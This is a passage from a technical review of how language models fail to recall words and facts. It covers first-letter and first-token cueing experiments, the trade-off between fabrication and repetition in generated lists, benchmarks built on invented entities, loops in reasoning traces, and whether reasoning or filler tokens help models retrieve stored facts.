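| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue added 50.3 points in English and 29.8 in Chinese (calculated before rounding), and it helped every model in both languages. Models did worse with a wrong letter than with no letter, as expected if they follow the hint, because the right word no longer fits it.

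As in Kim and colleagues' test, one correct answer among many attempts is enough, so a letter that raised the chance per attempt to only 5% would bring out a word 64% of the time. The retry is scored the same way, so the comparison is fair. But while "unilateralism" became the model's most likely answer, a typical word among the 61.6% may not have.

The cue also brought out 49% of the English words that the models had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised. In Chinese, the figures were 25% and 36%. Something similar happens in people. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people learned 48 word pairs until they had gone through the list twice without a mistake, then failed to recognise about 10% of the words they had just learned to recall. A failed recognition test is therefore poor evidence that a word is missing from memory. Xia and colleagues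 treat availability as a matter of degree, with recognised words only easier to bring out.

Ambiguity in the definitions explains little of the gain from the letter, although the letter could indicate which of several acceptable words the researchers had in mind. Three annotators judged that only 330 of the 640 English definitions in the cue test picked out a single word. The gain was 50.5 points on those definitions and 50.1 on the rest.

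The Chinese results are also weaker on recognition. Xia and colleagues repeated the recognition test with wrong options closer in meaning to the definition, and also asked four of the models to define each word. If words that passed both tests count as recognised and words that failed the harder recognition test count as unrecognised, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised failures falls to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese. A stricter count, which treats a word as unrecognised if it failed either test or had an ambiguous result, lowers the ratio to 1.7 to 1 in English and 0.65 to 1 in Chinese, so most of the Chinese failures no longer qualify as words the model knows. Neither count changes the 29.8-point gain from the first character. The two languages are also hard to compare because the Chinese definitions come from a Taiwanese dictionary, while the word frequencies used to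 select them come from mainland China.

### One token at the start of an answer

Most closed-book questions ask for facts rather than for words that match a definition. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on such questions with a method called First-Token Cueing. They place the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue with greedy decoding. If the answer is Leonardo da Vinci and the model splits the first name into "Leon" and "ardo", the reply starts with "Leon" and the model has to write the rest. The main results leave out questions with single-token answers, about a tenth of the English questions, because the cue would give away the whole answer.

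Sok and colleagues chose the first token because that is where models are least certain. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities for the next token,

H = −Σ_i p(i) log p(i)

which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. When Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions, entropy was highest at the first token and then dropped sharply. A drop is to be expected, because the start of a name limits how it can continue. More tellingly, the entropy of the first token alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, and much better than that of the second or third token. Across 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, it predicted correctness with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.83. Sok and colleagues conclude that a model selects an answer at the first token and mostly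 just completes it afterwards.

On three English question sets, the cue corrected between 21.6% (Gemma 3 270M) and 48.6% (Llama 3.2 3B) of a model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, the share was between 40 and 49%. The share didn't fall in larger models. Llama 3.1 8B got 38% of the questions wrong and the 70B version 25%, but the cue corrected about 46% of the errors of each. The cue also made some right answers wrong, but in every model it corrected at least 3.7 errors for each right answer lost. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token of the answer corrected more errors than all longer beginnings of the answer put together.

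In about two-fifths of these errors by Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the model picked the wrong first token even though the correct one was among the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Averaged over all 16 models, the cue corrected 66% of errors when the correct first token had ranked second to fifth, and still corrected 30% when it had ranked below thousandth.

The content of the cue matters, since starting the answer with just any text does not help. A random token in the same position lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. In the two Llama 3.1 models, a plausible but wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points, and in the smaller one a generic opening phrase had almost no effect. These controls can't show that the models had stored the answers, however, because a correct token gives information about the answer and a wrong one misleads the model.

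### Retrieval or a search for something that fits

A model could answer correctly after a small cue without having stored the fact. The cue is only a small part of the answer, so the rest must come from the model's parameters, but these could supply the word or name without having stored its link to the question. For example, a model has certainly stored the name Paris. If asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and told that it begins with P, the model could pick Paris as the best-known city with that letter.

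On this rival account, the model searches the words it knows for one that fits both the question and the cue. Invented numbers show how closely such a search could reproduce the episode with "unilateralism". Suppose the model gives "isolationism" a probability of 99%, "unilateralism" 0.1%, and all other words beginning with u a combined 0.001%. It then has about a 2% chance of producing "unilateralism" at least once in 20 samples. If the letter u rules out every word that begins differently, the probability of "unilateralism" rises to 99%. This happens without any change in the model's memory, because the letter has removed a stronger competitor.

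Xia and colleagues made several comparisons to distinguish retrieval from such a search. They first gave models the opening letter or character of invented words. The models produced the intended string in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they don't just assemble an answer from the hint. But the prompt specifies a real word, and a search among known words would also fail to find an invented one. They next cued decoys, real words that were not the answer. Given a decoy's first letter, the models produced the decoy in 14 to 21% of English cases, compared with 53 to 73% for the true answer on the same items. This doesn't rule out a search either, because decoys fit the definition less well and a search would therefore favour the true answer.

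A more useful comparison uses only decoys that fit the definition about as well as the true answer does. In English, the true answer came out 62% of the time and the decoy 33%, which is hard to explain as a search for the best fit. But this result rests on only 44 definitions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese there was no clear difference (32% against 31%). Xia and colleagues also reasoned that if the letter works by narrowing a search, it should help more when fewer words share it. The cue brought out 65% of words in the third with the rarest first letters and 56% in the third with the most common. This small difference is in the direction the search account predicts, but it could be due to chance.

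For words, however, it may not matter much which account is right. To pick "unilateralism" from the words beginning with u because it fits the definition, a model must have stored what the word means, just as a crossword solver who gets a word from its first letter already knew it. The model lacked a reliable path from the meaning to the word, which is a problem of access under either account. Xia and colleagues likewise use "available" for words that have a low probability until a cue raises it. Some support comes from asking the models to think step by step, which doesn't reveal any letters. This recovered 31 percentage points more of the English failures than a retry with the same number of samples, but only 6 points more of the Chinese ones.

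With facts, the difference is more serious, because someone can guess Paris without knowing anything about the 1900 Olympics. Sok and colleagues therefore used a crossed-cue control, in which they paired questions that ask for the same type of answer, such as two places, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. Each token is the correct cue for one question and a wrong cue for the other, so tokens that are easy to continue whatever the question can't distort the comparison. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely first tokens. In the main analysis, the model's probabilities for the two cue tokens also had to be within a factor of about 2.7 of each other.

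Both cues made the four models in this test change their answers about equally often. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 74% of questions after the correct cue and 78% after the wrong one. So a change of answer after a cue mostly shows that the original answer was unstable. But the average entropy of the continuation was lower after the correct cue than after the wrong one on 60 to 67% of questions, depending on the model. If the cue gave only the type of answer and a plausible beginning, this figure should be 50%.

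Sok and colleagues say that models "often recognize" correct starts that they had not considered, but the effect is modest. A model that always preferred the correct start for 20 to 33% of questions and chose at random for the rest would get the same result. The true share could be higher, because entropy is a noisy measure. However, a model can prefer the correct start without having stored the exact fact. For example, a model that vaguely associates the 1900 Olympics with France would continue more confidently after "P" for Paris than after "L" for London.

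Sok and colleagues also had the two Llama 3.1 models write 16 reasoning traces for each question, without any cue. At least one trace reached the right answer for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected in the 8B model, and 62% in the 70B model. Their figures imply that the rates were only about 44% and 35% for errors that the cue had not corrected. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, given 16 attempts, and easy questions will respond better to any kind of help. But the models could evidently reach many of the answers without the cue, so the cue did not have to supply the missing knowledge.

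If models favour correct starts, they might find those starts without being told the answer. Sok and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each letter and digit. The right answer was among the 36 for 64% of questions. Using the model's own probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. Beam search, a standard method that tracks several of the most probable partial answers at once, reached 53.0%.

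Confidence often fails to favor the correct first character over the wrong one a model chose itself. Among questions where the model had started with the wrong character, the continuation from the correct character was more confident than the median of the other 35 in 83% of cases, but more confident than the continuation from the model's own wrong start in only 40%. Qwen's "isolationism" was just as hard to displace. Sok and colleagues therefore suggest that choosing the right start will need evidence from outside the model, such as a document search.

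### Why the cue failed on 300 other facts

Xia and colleagues also ran their test on 300 English items other than dictionary words, and there the cue almost never worked. Among the failures that the models recognised, the correct cue brought out 2.0% of the answers (6 of 303, pooled over four models), and a wrong cue brought out 1.3%. They take this as a sign that the effect is specific to words. Yet Sok and colleagues corrected between a fifth and a half of errors on factual questions. The tests differ in several respects:

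| | Xia and colleagues, words | Xia and colleagues, other items | Sok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | English dictionary definitions | 120 capitals, 90 chemical elements, 90 two-digit multiplications | English trivia and search-engine questions |
| What counts as failure | 21 wrong attempts | 21 wrong attempts | One wrong greedy answer |
| Cue | First letter, as a hint in the prompt | Same procedure | First token, at the start of the reply |
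| What counts as success | Correct in any of 21 attempts | Correct in any of 21 attempts | Correct in one greedy answer |
| Success after the cue | 63% of recognised failures | 2.0% of recognised failures | 22 to 49% of all errors |

Sok and colleagues count an error after a single attempt, so their errors include many that the model would have corrected on another try. In Xia and colleagues' data, the models had missed 35% of the English words after the greedy answer and one sample, but only 22% after all 20 samples. A stricter definition of failure would lower the success rate of First-Token Cueing, but probably not to 2%, because the cue corrected 30% of errors even when the model had ranked the correct token below the thousandth place. Strict selection alone doesn't make a cue fail either, because a cue still brought out most of the dictionary words, which had gone through the same 21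 attempts. Xia and colleagues' rule for success, however, is more lenient, since they give the cued model many chances and Sok and colleagues give it one.

A token usually gives the model more information than a letter. In the English questions, the first token averages 3 to 4 characters, and it has at least four in a third to a half of them. Accuracy rose more when the token was longer. Sok and colleagues also tested seven languages, and every model improved in all of them, but gains were much smaller in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. Even one letter helps with facts, though. When they restricted the first token of Llama 3.1 8B to tokens beginning with the correct character, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 60.5%, compared with 64.9% for the full token. These figures include single-token answers, for which the full token is the whole answer, so the letter accounts for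 at least two-thirds of the gain.

How the model receives the letter affects the result. When Sok and colleagues wrote the letter at the start of the reply as a separate token, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points because the model switched to names that it normally begins with that token. For example, George Carlin became Gore Vidal. But when Xia and colleagues gave the letter as a hint in the prompt, it worked well for dictionary words.

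Most of the failures on the 300 items were probably multiplications. The set contains 90 of them, and it also contains capitals and chemical elements, which are among the best-known facts. The four models ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, yet they all failed on between 96 and 101 items, whereas their failure rates on the English words ranged from 14.5 to 29.4%. Xia and colleagues point out that their recognition test labelled arithmetic as something the model knew but could not produce. They add that a model can compute a product from the question but cannot compute the form of a word. The first digit of 47 × 86 helps someone recall the rest only if they have memorised the product.

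If this explanation is right, the 2.0% provides almost no information about names, places and other facts that a model has to recall, and the two studies don't conflict. Counting the failures on capitals and elements separately would test it, although there may be too few to show much. A better test would put the trivia questions through Xia and colleagues' full procedure, with 21 failed attempts, a single letter and an unchanged retry as the baseline.

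## Invented answers, repetition and loops

In ordinary use, a model that can't recall an answer doesn't get its first letter as a hint, but it still has to write something. Often it fabricates, giving an answer that is specific, fluent and false. The term applies however the model arrived at the answer, so it covers two errors that look quite different. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, while Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" instead of "unilateralism" in all 21 attempts.

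Only the birthday seems made up in the everyday sense. Any day of the year would complete the sentence, and the model gave one with little to favour it over the others. "Isolationism" is a real word with a related meaning, and the model produced it every time, so the error is better described as a stable wrong association. The definition leads to that word so strongly that the right one hardly ever appears.

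The evidence is better for the stable word than for the changing dates. Twenty identical samples put the combined probability of all other answers below about 14%. But even if DeepSeek-V3 gave a single date an 80% probability, three samples would all differ about 10% of the time. The source of Qwen's association is also unclear, since the model may have learned a wrong meaning for "isolationism". Asking it to define that word would help, because a correct definition would mean that the error occurs only when the model goes from a meaning to a word. Xia and colleagues asked models to define the right words, but not the wrong ones the models had given.

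Fabrication covers both cases in what follows, because a reader who sees a single reply can't tell them apart.

### Repetition and fabrication as substitutes

Researchers had mostly studied repetitive text and false statements as separate problems. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues proposed that a model falls back on one or the other when it lacks the knowledge to continue. The simplest fallback is to copy earlier text word for word. The next is degenerate text, which varies a pattern, for example by restating earlier facts in other words or listing web addresses that differ by one letter. The most complex is fabrication, which the paper calls hallucination.

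They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaFacts | 95 questions with short lists of well-known answers | 25 colours in the Olympic rings (there are five) |
| Qampari | 100 list questions based on Wikipedia | 25 manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami |
| FakeQampari | Qampari questions with invented subjects | 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, who does not exist |
| BioGeneration | Biographies of 125 people, from obscure to famous | A biography of Harrison Ford |

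For the three list datasets, the prompt is the heading of a 25-item list, and the model continues it, usually with greedy decoding. A program labels each item as correct or fabricated when it first appears and as a repetition each time it recurs. One list of planets began with the eight planets, then added Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. The remaining twelve places were filled by repeating Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. Astronomers have at some time classed all five extra bodies as planets, so these "hallucinations" are near misses.

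The Pythia models allow the cleanest comparison across sizes because they all had the same training data. Larger models gave more correct items, more fabricated ones and fewer repetitions, and the OLMo and Llama 2 families followed the same pattern. Longer training had a similar effect. After training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself, while later versions recalled and fabricated more. Instruction tuning also moved models from repetition towards fabrication. Llama 3 70B was an exception, giving fewer items of every kind because it stopped early or changed the subject.

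When the subjects were invented, fabricated items rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and the models never abstained. In the biographies, larger Pythia models made more claims about obscure people, including more false ones. Ivgi and colleagues note that earlier work had found larger models in a family to be more precise. Both can be true, because a longer biography can contain more false claims even if they make up a smaller share of the total.

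Much of this evidence does not concern failed recall. The model that listed 25 planets had recalled all eight, and an invented artist has no manga to recall. After listing the last true item, even a model with perfect memory must fabricate, repeat itself or stop. Base models seldom stop, because pretraining gives them few examples of ending a text early. The biographies are a better test of recall, because their subjects exist and have Wikipedia articles.

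Ivgi and colleagues partly answered this objection by removing the number 25 from the TriviaFacts headings. Repetitions still fell from an average of 16.4 in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while fabrications rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

### What temperature and instructions change

Raising the sampling temperature produced the same trade-off within a single model. Pythia 12B repeated itself less and fabricated more at higher temperatures. It also gave fewer correct items, perhaps because sampling can miss the most likely token. If the first token of a correct name has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at a temperature of 1 misses it about half the time. A user who raises the temperature to stop loops may therefore get errors that are harder to notice.

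Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, but nearly all of the models fabricated more than before. The researchers suggest that the models were "sure" of their false items. However, the heading still specified 25 items, which conflicted with the instruction to stop.

Base models were given three worked examples of lists that stopped early. One was headed as a list of 25 moons of Mars but gave only Phobos and Deimos before a new list began. The examples had little effect on Pythia and OLMo models, which still fabricated more than seven items per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often moved on to a new topic, although the fabricated share still grew with model size. Ivgi and colleagues conclude that fallback behaviours are inherent in pretrained models and unavoidable under uncertainty.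 The Llama results suggest a weaker conclusion, since some models can stop when the prompt includes examples of stopping.

### The order within a single list

The fallbacks also follow an order within one answer. In Pythia 12B's lists, correct items almost always came first, then fabricated ones, then repetitions. To measure this, Ivgi and colleagues label a correct item 3, a fabricated one 2 and a repetition 1, and define

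ShiftScore = number of neighbouring pairs with f(i+1) ≥ f(i) / (n − 1)

where f(i) is the label of item i and n is the number of items. Take an invented list of the moons of Mars that reads Phobos, Deimos, Titan, Phobos. Titan orbits Saturn, so the labels are 3, 3, 2, 1. Only the first of the three neighbouring pairs satisfies the inequality, and the score is 1/3. The opposite order, 1, 2, 3, 3, would score 1.

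The printed formula therefore gives higher scores to the reverse of the order the researchers describe. With ≤ in place of ≥, the list of moons scores 1, as it should. The ≥ is probably a misprint, because their plots of individual lists show correct items first.

Their significance test doesn't establish the direction. They compared the scores with those of randomly shuffled lists and found p-values below 10⁻⁸ for every model and dataset tested. They infer the direction from a positive Mann–Whitney U statistic, but U is a count, so it can't be negative.

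Part of the order also follows from how the items are labelled. The first item can't be a repetition, and even a program that drew names at random from a small pool would repeat itself more as the list grew. The labelling doesn't require correct items to come before fabricated ones, so that part of the order is more informative. It fits the idea that well-learned items have the highest probabilities and come out first.

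For the biographies, Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of distinct tokens by the length of the text, so a lower score means more repetition. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically score 0.7 to 0.8. The scores of weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and those of stronger models fell more slowly. Repetition therefore develops gradually, and models reword earlier facts before they copy them exactly.

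### Lists and invented subjects in newer models

The newest models in these experiments, the Llama 3 family, date from 2024. A more recent test of lists comes from Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, who put 9,045 questions to 34 models. Each answer is a list of 3 to 10 items from a Wikipedia table, such as the Bruno Mars songs that earned him a particular award nomination. A program pairs the model's items with those in the reference list, and a second model judges each pair. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's items that are right) with recall (the share of the reference items that it found):

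F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model lists four songs and two of them are among the three correct ones, precision is 50%, recall is 67% and F1 is 57%.

Without reasoning, no model reached 37%. Reasoning improved factual accuracy in every model that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested with it, and supplying the Wikipedia page raised scores sharply. They conclude that models can organise facts but struggle to retrieve them. However, a page also supplies facts that a model never stored, so this comparison can't separate recall failures from encoding failures. Long lists remain hard, but F1 drops for omissions and formatting errors as well as for fabricated items, so it can't show whether newer models still replace repetition with fabrication.

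The evidence on invented subjects is more direct. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) built 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". It kept only names that did not occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models about them and counted every reply that treated the name as real.

Newer models often decline to answer, unlike the models Ivgi and colleagues studied, but this depends heavily on what they are asked. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated an invented term as real 6% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 42% of the time when asked what it meant. The rate no longer changes consistently with model size. For questions about meaning, it fell in the Qwen 3 family from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 26% to 51% between the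 8B and 70B models.

Questions about invented names have no true answer to recall, but they may indicate how models respond to real names they hardly know. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with those on rare real names (0.78) and much less with those on common ones (0.31). This doesn't show that errors on invented and rare names have the same cause.

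Models sometimes invent facts even when they decline to answer. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented claims in 11. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", for instance, Mistral 7B replied that the event was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened.

Models also invent things in programming, where the task is not to recall a single fact. *Refusing the Impossible* reports a 2026 test in which 17 models received 270 impossible requests. They responded with code that had no basis 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time.

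### Training a model to stop

To list only what it has stored, a model must also stop after the last item. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, using the diaries of invented people. Each diary had one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document with a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and a few details, such as the time of day. The model had to recall all of a person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no mistakes.

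The researchers fine-tuned OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5 models of up to about 3 billion parameters on all the diaries and 90% of the question-answer pairs. They used the remaining pairs for validation and testing. Each model had therefore seen every diary entry and many complete lists, but not the complete list for any person in the test.

Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries. Larger OPT and Pythia models stopped at the right point, and so did larger Flan-T5 models after training on more diaries. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million parameters answered 92% of the test questions perfectly, compared with 22% for a Pythia model with 70 million. The same Pythia model reached 46% when the researchers trained it from random starting weights, so size was not the only reason for the gap. Questions about diarists with eight entries were no harder than questions about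 those with one.

Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models know how much they know about a topic. But a model could do this without holding a total in advance, by checking after each entry whether it has stored another with the next number and stopping if it hasn't. When the researchers started an answer with the second entry, the models continued with the third and fourth, which fits this account. When the answer started with the last entry followed by the first, the models continued in order but eventually skipped some entries.

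Either way, the experiment tests recall, and it counts against the claim that models can't avoid continuing past the end of what they know. The models had thousands of examples of when to stop, whereas a heading that promises 25 planets encourages a model to keep going. But the skill may not transfer to ordinary knowledge. The diaries were short, numbered and repeated often enough in training for the models to memorise them, and the researchers note that the models overfitted to the task. A director's films aren't numbered in this way, and a model asked to list them all may have stored only some of the titles.

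### Loops in reasoning traces

Verbatim repetition has become less common in ordinary chat models, but it has returned in reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a maths contest for high-school students (*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, 2025). They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times. These problems test mathematical reasoning rather than factual recall.

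All the models looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose traces it was trained on, looped in 4%. Most models looped more on harder problems. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, the rate was 51% on the 20 hardest problems and 13% on the 20 easiest. Pipis and colleagues infer that loops arise from errors in learning, because a student model that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher.

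Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which such errors cause loops, one of which they call risk aversion. Suppose the training traces make progress 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. Making progress requires choosing the right one of five steps, which depends on details the student failed to learn. The student therefore divides the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Going back keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the student can't distinguish n hard ones, each hard step gets (1 − p)/n. Small models that Pipis and colleagues trained to find paths through a graph behaved this way.

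The other mechanism can occur even when no step is hard. If several next steps are about equally good, small errors in training make the model favour one of them. It tends to favour the same one whenever a similar point comes up again, and with greedy decoding it then makes the same choice each time. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B misapplied the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

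Risk aversion could also explain the trade-off between repetition and fabrication in lists. Suppose a model has a 30% probability of repeating an earlier item and a 14% probability of giving each of five new items, only one of which is right. Greedy decoding repeats the earlier item. Sampling at a temperature of 1 repeats it 30% of the time, gives a wrong new item 56% of the time and gives the right one 14% of the time. Neither group tested this explanation, so it remains an analogy between maths and recall.

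A higher temperature largely removed the loops in the maths problems, but the OpenThinker students still wrote much longer traces than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues call a higher temperature a stopgap because the added randomness helps a model leave a loop but doesn't make it better at finding the right step.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, designed 700 problems to provoke loops. The set, LoopBench, includes long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes, so it doesn't test recall either. They separated numerical loops, in which digits cycle, from statement loops, in which whole sentences do. The table gives the percentage of responses that looped:

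| Model | AIME 2025, all loops | LoopBench, numerical | LoopBench, statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.7 | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0.0 | 24.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.3 |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops appeared mostly in reasoning models. Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in both studies, the larger distilled Qwen models looped less than the smaller ones. Differences in training between model families may hide the effect of size.

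Statement loops typically began when the model could neither solve the problem nor stop. Sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait" became frequent, and the model tried the same ideas again in new words. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's activations and found that the reasoning began to cycle through the same groups before it repeated any text exactly. The biographies showed a similar progression from reworded facts to exact copies, but it began with gaps in knowledge rather than a hard problem.

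### Traces that never reach an answer

Very long outputs have not disappeared from newer models; Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, provoked them even in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with artificially constructed prompts. A more direct link to missing knowledge comes from Jung and Gonen's invented terms. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, at three levels of reasoning effort and recorded the percentage of responses that reached a final answer before the token limit:

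| Question about an invented term | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 100.0 | 97.9 | 26.9 |
| What does it mean? | 99.9 | 80.5 | 3.6 |
| When did it originate? | 99.8 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Where did it originate? | 99.8 | 24.5 | 0.2 |

At high effort, the model finished only 2 of 2,120 responses to questions about dates and places for invented terms. High effort makes traces longer, so some would probably have run out of tokens on real terms too. But the model finished far more often when it could answer that the term didn't exist than when the question assumed that it did. This suggests that the traces ran on partly because there was no answer to find. The completion rates don't show whether the unfinished traces repeated themselves or kept trying new possibilities.

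The behaviour also varies between models, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B finished at least 96% of its responses about the same terms. Unfinished responses also complicate comparisons of error rates. GPT-OSS-20B treated invented terms as real in 55% of its finished answers about dates at low effort and in 31% at medium effort. Almost half of the responses at medium effort never reached an answer and were not counted, so the lower rate may not be an improvement.

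## Reasoning as repeated search of memory

GPT-OSS-20B used up its tokens searching for dates that don't exist. When a fact does exist, a written search often finds it, though it isn't obvious why. Writing out intermediate results helps with long division, but some questions have none. For example, a model either stored the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame (2018) or it didn't. Even so, in Calderon and colleagues' study, thinking recovered roughly half of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall without it.

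A reasoning trace might help by giving the network more computation before it answers. Its words might also act as cues, like the first letters that Xia and colleagues supplied, but written by the model itself. Or the trace might let the model make more guesses.

### Answers within reach

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that gives the same right answers more often from one that finds new ones. Researchers use pass@k for this, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per question (at least k), counting the c correct ones and averaging this quantity over all questions:

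pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 100 samples and k = 10, the fraction is (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) = 0.81, and pass@10 is about 19%. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 18.3% here and underestimates pass@k on average.

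Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 5% to 50% on one question, and from 0.01% to 5% on another. With 100 samples, the model answers the first question correctly at least once more than 99% of the time, with or without reasoning, so the gap nearly disappears. For the second question, reasoning raises that chance from about 1% to 99%. A gap that persists over many samples therefore suggests that reasoning produces right answers the model almost never gives without it.

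Pass@k measures a model's potential rather than its usefulness. Chen and colleagues compare it to letting an oracle pick the best of k samples. Programmers can run tests to find a correct sample, but someone who asks for a date can't. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Pass@k* that a large k rewards lucky guesses, as Kim and colleagues' many rewordings can. On a set of maths problems with only 30 different answers, an ordinary model reached a pass@k of 100% given 8,192 samples. Questions that ask for a year have the same weakness, because the number of plausible years is limited.

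### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched off without changing the parameters: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 1,000 hard questions on many topics from SimpleQA-Verified. They also answered 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions that asked for manufacturers, record labels, authors and spouses, which are difficult to guess correctly.

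Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew towards 100. It nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The gain doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the researchers found no sign that reasoning helped more on the complex ones, although that group was small.

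Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out answers that are otherwise "effectively unreachable", but this depends partly on how they sampled. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose only among the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability. If the first token of the right answer falls outside that group, as it often did in Sok and colleagues' tests, no number of samples will produce the answer. For Qwen3-32B, the cut-off was 80% with reasoning off and 95% with it on, which may account for part of the near-doubling. Reasoning gets around the cut-off because traces vary, so the model starts its answer from a different context each time. Sampling without a cut-off would show how much of the gap between reasoning on and off remains.

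### A trace with nothing in it

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether computation alone helps by replacing each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think," repeated to the length of the original trace. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

Some of this improvement could come from turning reasoning on, if training had made the model better in that mode. To check, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." with reasoning on. Repeating the phrase gave a consistently higher pass@k, so length matters too. They call this the computational buffer effect.

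Filler can help because the network processes every token, even a meaningless one, and later tokens can draw on what it computed at earlier ones. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as a way round the limited depth of a single pass through the network. However, fixed text adds width, in the form of more places to hold and combine partial results, rather than depth, since information still moves up through the same number of layers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) supports this account. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks gave DeepSeek-V3 rows of dots before it answered questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and could read the retrieved facts from its activations over the dots. In a related task with several steps of algebra, the computation looked like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions. These tasks add arithmetic to recall, though, and when the model failed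 to add two facts, both were usually readable and only the sum was missing.

In the Pennington example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it, although in its reasoning it only restated the question and planned a web search. Filler text of similar length also led to 2018, while a single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer. Because this is one example and the years are adjacent, the result could easily be luck, so the averages are better evidence.

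On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Filler never matched the pass@k of real traces, but it came much closer on single answers. The model scored 27.9% and 56.9% with its own traces, on the slightly smaller question sets for which the researchers give this figure, and 26.2% and 55.4% with filler. The content of a trace therefore seems to matter mostly for answers that the model rarely gives.

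### Cues the model writes for itself

The real traces rarely contained deductions. In them, the model listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or planned searches it couldn't run. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling related facts helped the model retrieve the answer. In people, thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve, and the researchers call the equivalent in models factual priming.

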